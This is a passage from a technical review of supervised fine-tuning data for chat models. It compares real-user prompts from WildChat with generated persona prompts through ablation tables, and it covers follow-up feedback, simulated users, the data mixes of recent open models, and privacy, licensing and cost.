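| Without persona prompts | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 30.1 |

Removing either WildChat or the persona prompts lowered the average by more than the 0.3-point spread between random seeds. WildChat mainly helped with chat, while the persona prompts mainly helped with following instructions such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs". Without the persona prompts, the IFEval score fell 19 points, partly because the model lost practice for the test. The developers had built those prompts around the 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval checks. Lambert and colleagues write that grade-school maths also suffered without the persona prompts, but their table shows a small rise, from 76.2 to 76.8.

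These experiments removed the answers along with the prompts and left less training data. They show that each dataset contributed something, but not whether WildChat helped because real people wrote its prompts. To test this, the developers would have had to replace WildChat's 100,000 prompts with the same number of generated everyday requests, answered by the same model.

Olmo 3's developers instead started from a base mix of 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 more of one kind at a time.

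| Model type | Added data | Average | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Nothing | 39.2 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning | WildChat and Open Assistant | 44.2 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| Reasoning | Persona prompts with precise instructions | 45.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| Ordinary chat | Nothing | 29.0 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| Ordinary chat | WildChat | 30.9 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| Ordinary chat | Precise instructions | 30.7 | 5.5 | 74.1 |

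For the reasoning model, the generated prompts raised the chat score by 15 points, nearly as much as the 20 points from human-written ones. For the ordinary model, prompts with precise instructions did not raise the chat score, while WildChat more than tripled it. The starting data may explain the difference. The reasoning mix came from OpenThoughts3, which contains maths, science and coding problems, so almost any everyday request would have added something new. The ordinary mix came from Olmo's previous training set, which already covered general requests. A developer who tests real prompts by adding them to a very narrow dataset may therefore credit them with a gain that cheaper generated prompts would also have produced.

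### What users write after the first answer

Each example in Alpaca and the basic version of Magpie has one request and one answer. Real users often reply to an answer, and their replies show what was wrong with it. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages by type.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
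| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with a correction, clarification or other feedback | 26.5% |
| The same request again, with nothing added | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Feedback is about 20 times as common as praise and makes up 83% of messages after the fifth turn. These messages are short, averaging 272 characters compared with 725 for first requests. A dataset of only opening requests contains no such feedback, even if the requests are worded realistically.

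Jin and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message. For example, if a user asks how to start drawing daily, gets a general answer and replies, "Could you provide more details?", the model writes a fuller answer. They then trained the model to prefer the rewritten answers to the originals. As a control, they had the model write a new answer without seeing the original answer or the feedback. For the WildChat column, OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's original answers in held-out conversations.

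| Training | WildChat conversations | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement came from training on rewritten answers, with or without the feedback. The feedback added 5.7 points on real conversations but about one point or less on the two benchmarks, which consist of isolated requests. The benchmark results alone could easily make follow-up messages seem worthless.

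The feedback was useful only after heavy filtering. Training gained 23.4 points on the WildChat test when a reward model removed poor examples, but only 2.5 points without it. Some users gave harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests. Variety among users also helped, since data from 1,268 people worked better than the same amount from 10 heavy users. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on GPT's text, which weakened the setup because some users were then complaining about an answer that was no longer in the conversation.

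### Simulated users

A model can also play the user and write the follow-ups. Jin and colleagues did this for maths because they found no open collection of real conversations about complex reasoning problems. They took 10,000 faulty solutions and had a simulated user point to the wrong step without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised Llama's average on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8. However, human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, so the simulated user didn't have to find them. Jin and colleagues also didn't report results for solutions revised without the hint, so the simulated feedback may explain only part of the gain.

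*UserRL* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It has eight environments in which a model talks to a simulated user and receives feedback and rewards at each turn. The trained models also did well with other simulated users and, in some evaluations, with real people. Reinforcement learning improved the models much less when they had not had supervised training first.

Success with a simulated user may not carry over to a product whose customers are less patient or precise. Builders can roughly check a simulator against WildChat's figures. A simulator that praises every second answer, or whose corrections are as long as its first requests, doesn't behave like WildChat's users. Builders who have a few real conversations can also cut each one off after the first answer, have the simulator write the next message, and compare it with what the person wrote.

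### What recent open recipes contain

Developers who publish their training data generally use both kinds of prompt. This table counts WildChat and persona prompts in the supervised stage.

| Model | Prompts in total | From WildChat | Written from personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,344 | 100,000 (10.6%) | 284,919 (30.3%) |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 83,054 (3.7%) | 223,123 (9.8%) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 2,152,112 | 302,406 (14.1%) | 254,936 (11.8%) |

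The two columns don't cover all real or all generated prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct also uses some questions that users of search tools agreed to share, and about 200,000 of its tool-use examples involve simulated users. Most of the rest comes from collections for maths, coding, safety and other skills. The reasoning model has the smallest share of WildChat prompts because over half of its prompts are for maths and coding. Its developers chose a larger share for the ordinary model, which they designed for everyday requests.

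NVIDIA's Nemotron models rely more heavily on real prompts for conversation. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists prompts from LMSYS and about 550,000 from WildChat, all with new answers from Qwen3-235B. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes 4.6 million chat samples with prompts from the same two collections. It adds about 700,000 conversations in which one copy of GPT-OSS-120B writes the user's turns and another writes the assistant's. These are counts of samples, and several can share the same prompt.

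The developers of Olmo 3 and Nemotron Nano 2 kept old prompts from real users but replaced many of the old answers, an approach that Ma and colleagues' results support. The developers' choices are weaker evidence that real prompts are necessary, because WildChat and LMSYS are free to download and developers might include them even if generated prompts would work almost as well.

### Privacy, consent, licenses and cost

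WildChat's users agreed in advance to the release of their conversations. ShareGPT's users posted theirs online without agreeing to their use in training, so the Tülu 3 developers excluded ShareGPT and a second dataset that contained its prompts. But users can't consent for the people named in an email they paste in, and Yu, Kairouz and colleagues found business emails and a medical report among the prompts they examined.

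A company that wants to train on its own users' chats needs permission too, and some users will refuse, as ChatGPT users can. The remaining prompts may underrepresent sensitive questions, since the people who ask them have the most reason to refuse. A builder should therefore record which terms applied when each prompt arrived, and should not assume that consenting users' prompts represent everyone's.

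License labels can be unreliable. Zhu and colleagues list ShareGPT under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, despite doubts about where the data came from. They list the license of LMSYS-Chat-1M as unknown, while Ma and colleagues describe it as permissive for commercial use. The license Zhu and colleagues list for WildChat differs from the one in WildChat's own paper. It is safest to read the terms on the dataset's own page and keep a copy. The answers in these datasets need a separate check, since some companies forbid using their models' outputs to develop other models. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by having open-weight models write new answers.

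Collecting new prompts is slow and can be expensive. Zhao and colleagues took more than a year to gather WildChat, and had to suspend the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 for lack of money. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, count more than 11.4 million generated instructions in the Magpie datasets. But both kinds of prompt need answers, and answering a prompt costs far more than generating one. Generated prompts therefore save little over a free public collection when training a general assistant, but save much more in a specialized field or a language that the public collections barely cover.

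Translation is another option in the second case. Ma and colleagues machine-translated their real prompts into Japanese and had Gemma 2 27B answer them. All five models they trained scored higher on a Japanese version of MT-Bench with this data than with an existing synthetic set, although the synthetic set was only about a ninth as large. The translated prompts taught the models to follow Japanese instructions, but not much about Japan. For questions about local history or customs, a builder would still need a base model trained on enough Japanese text.
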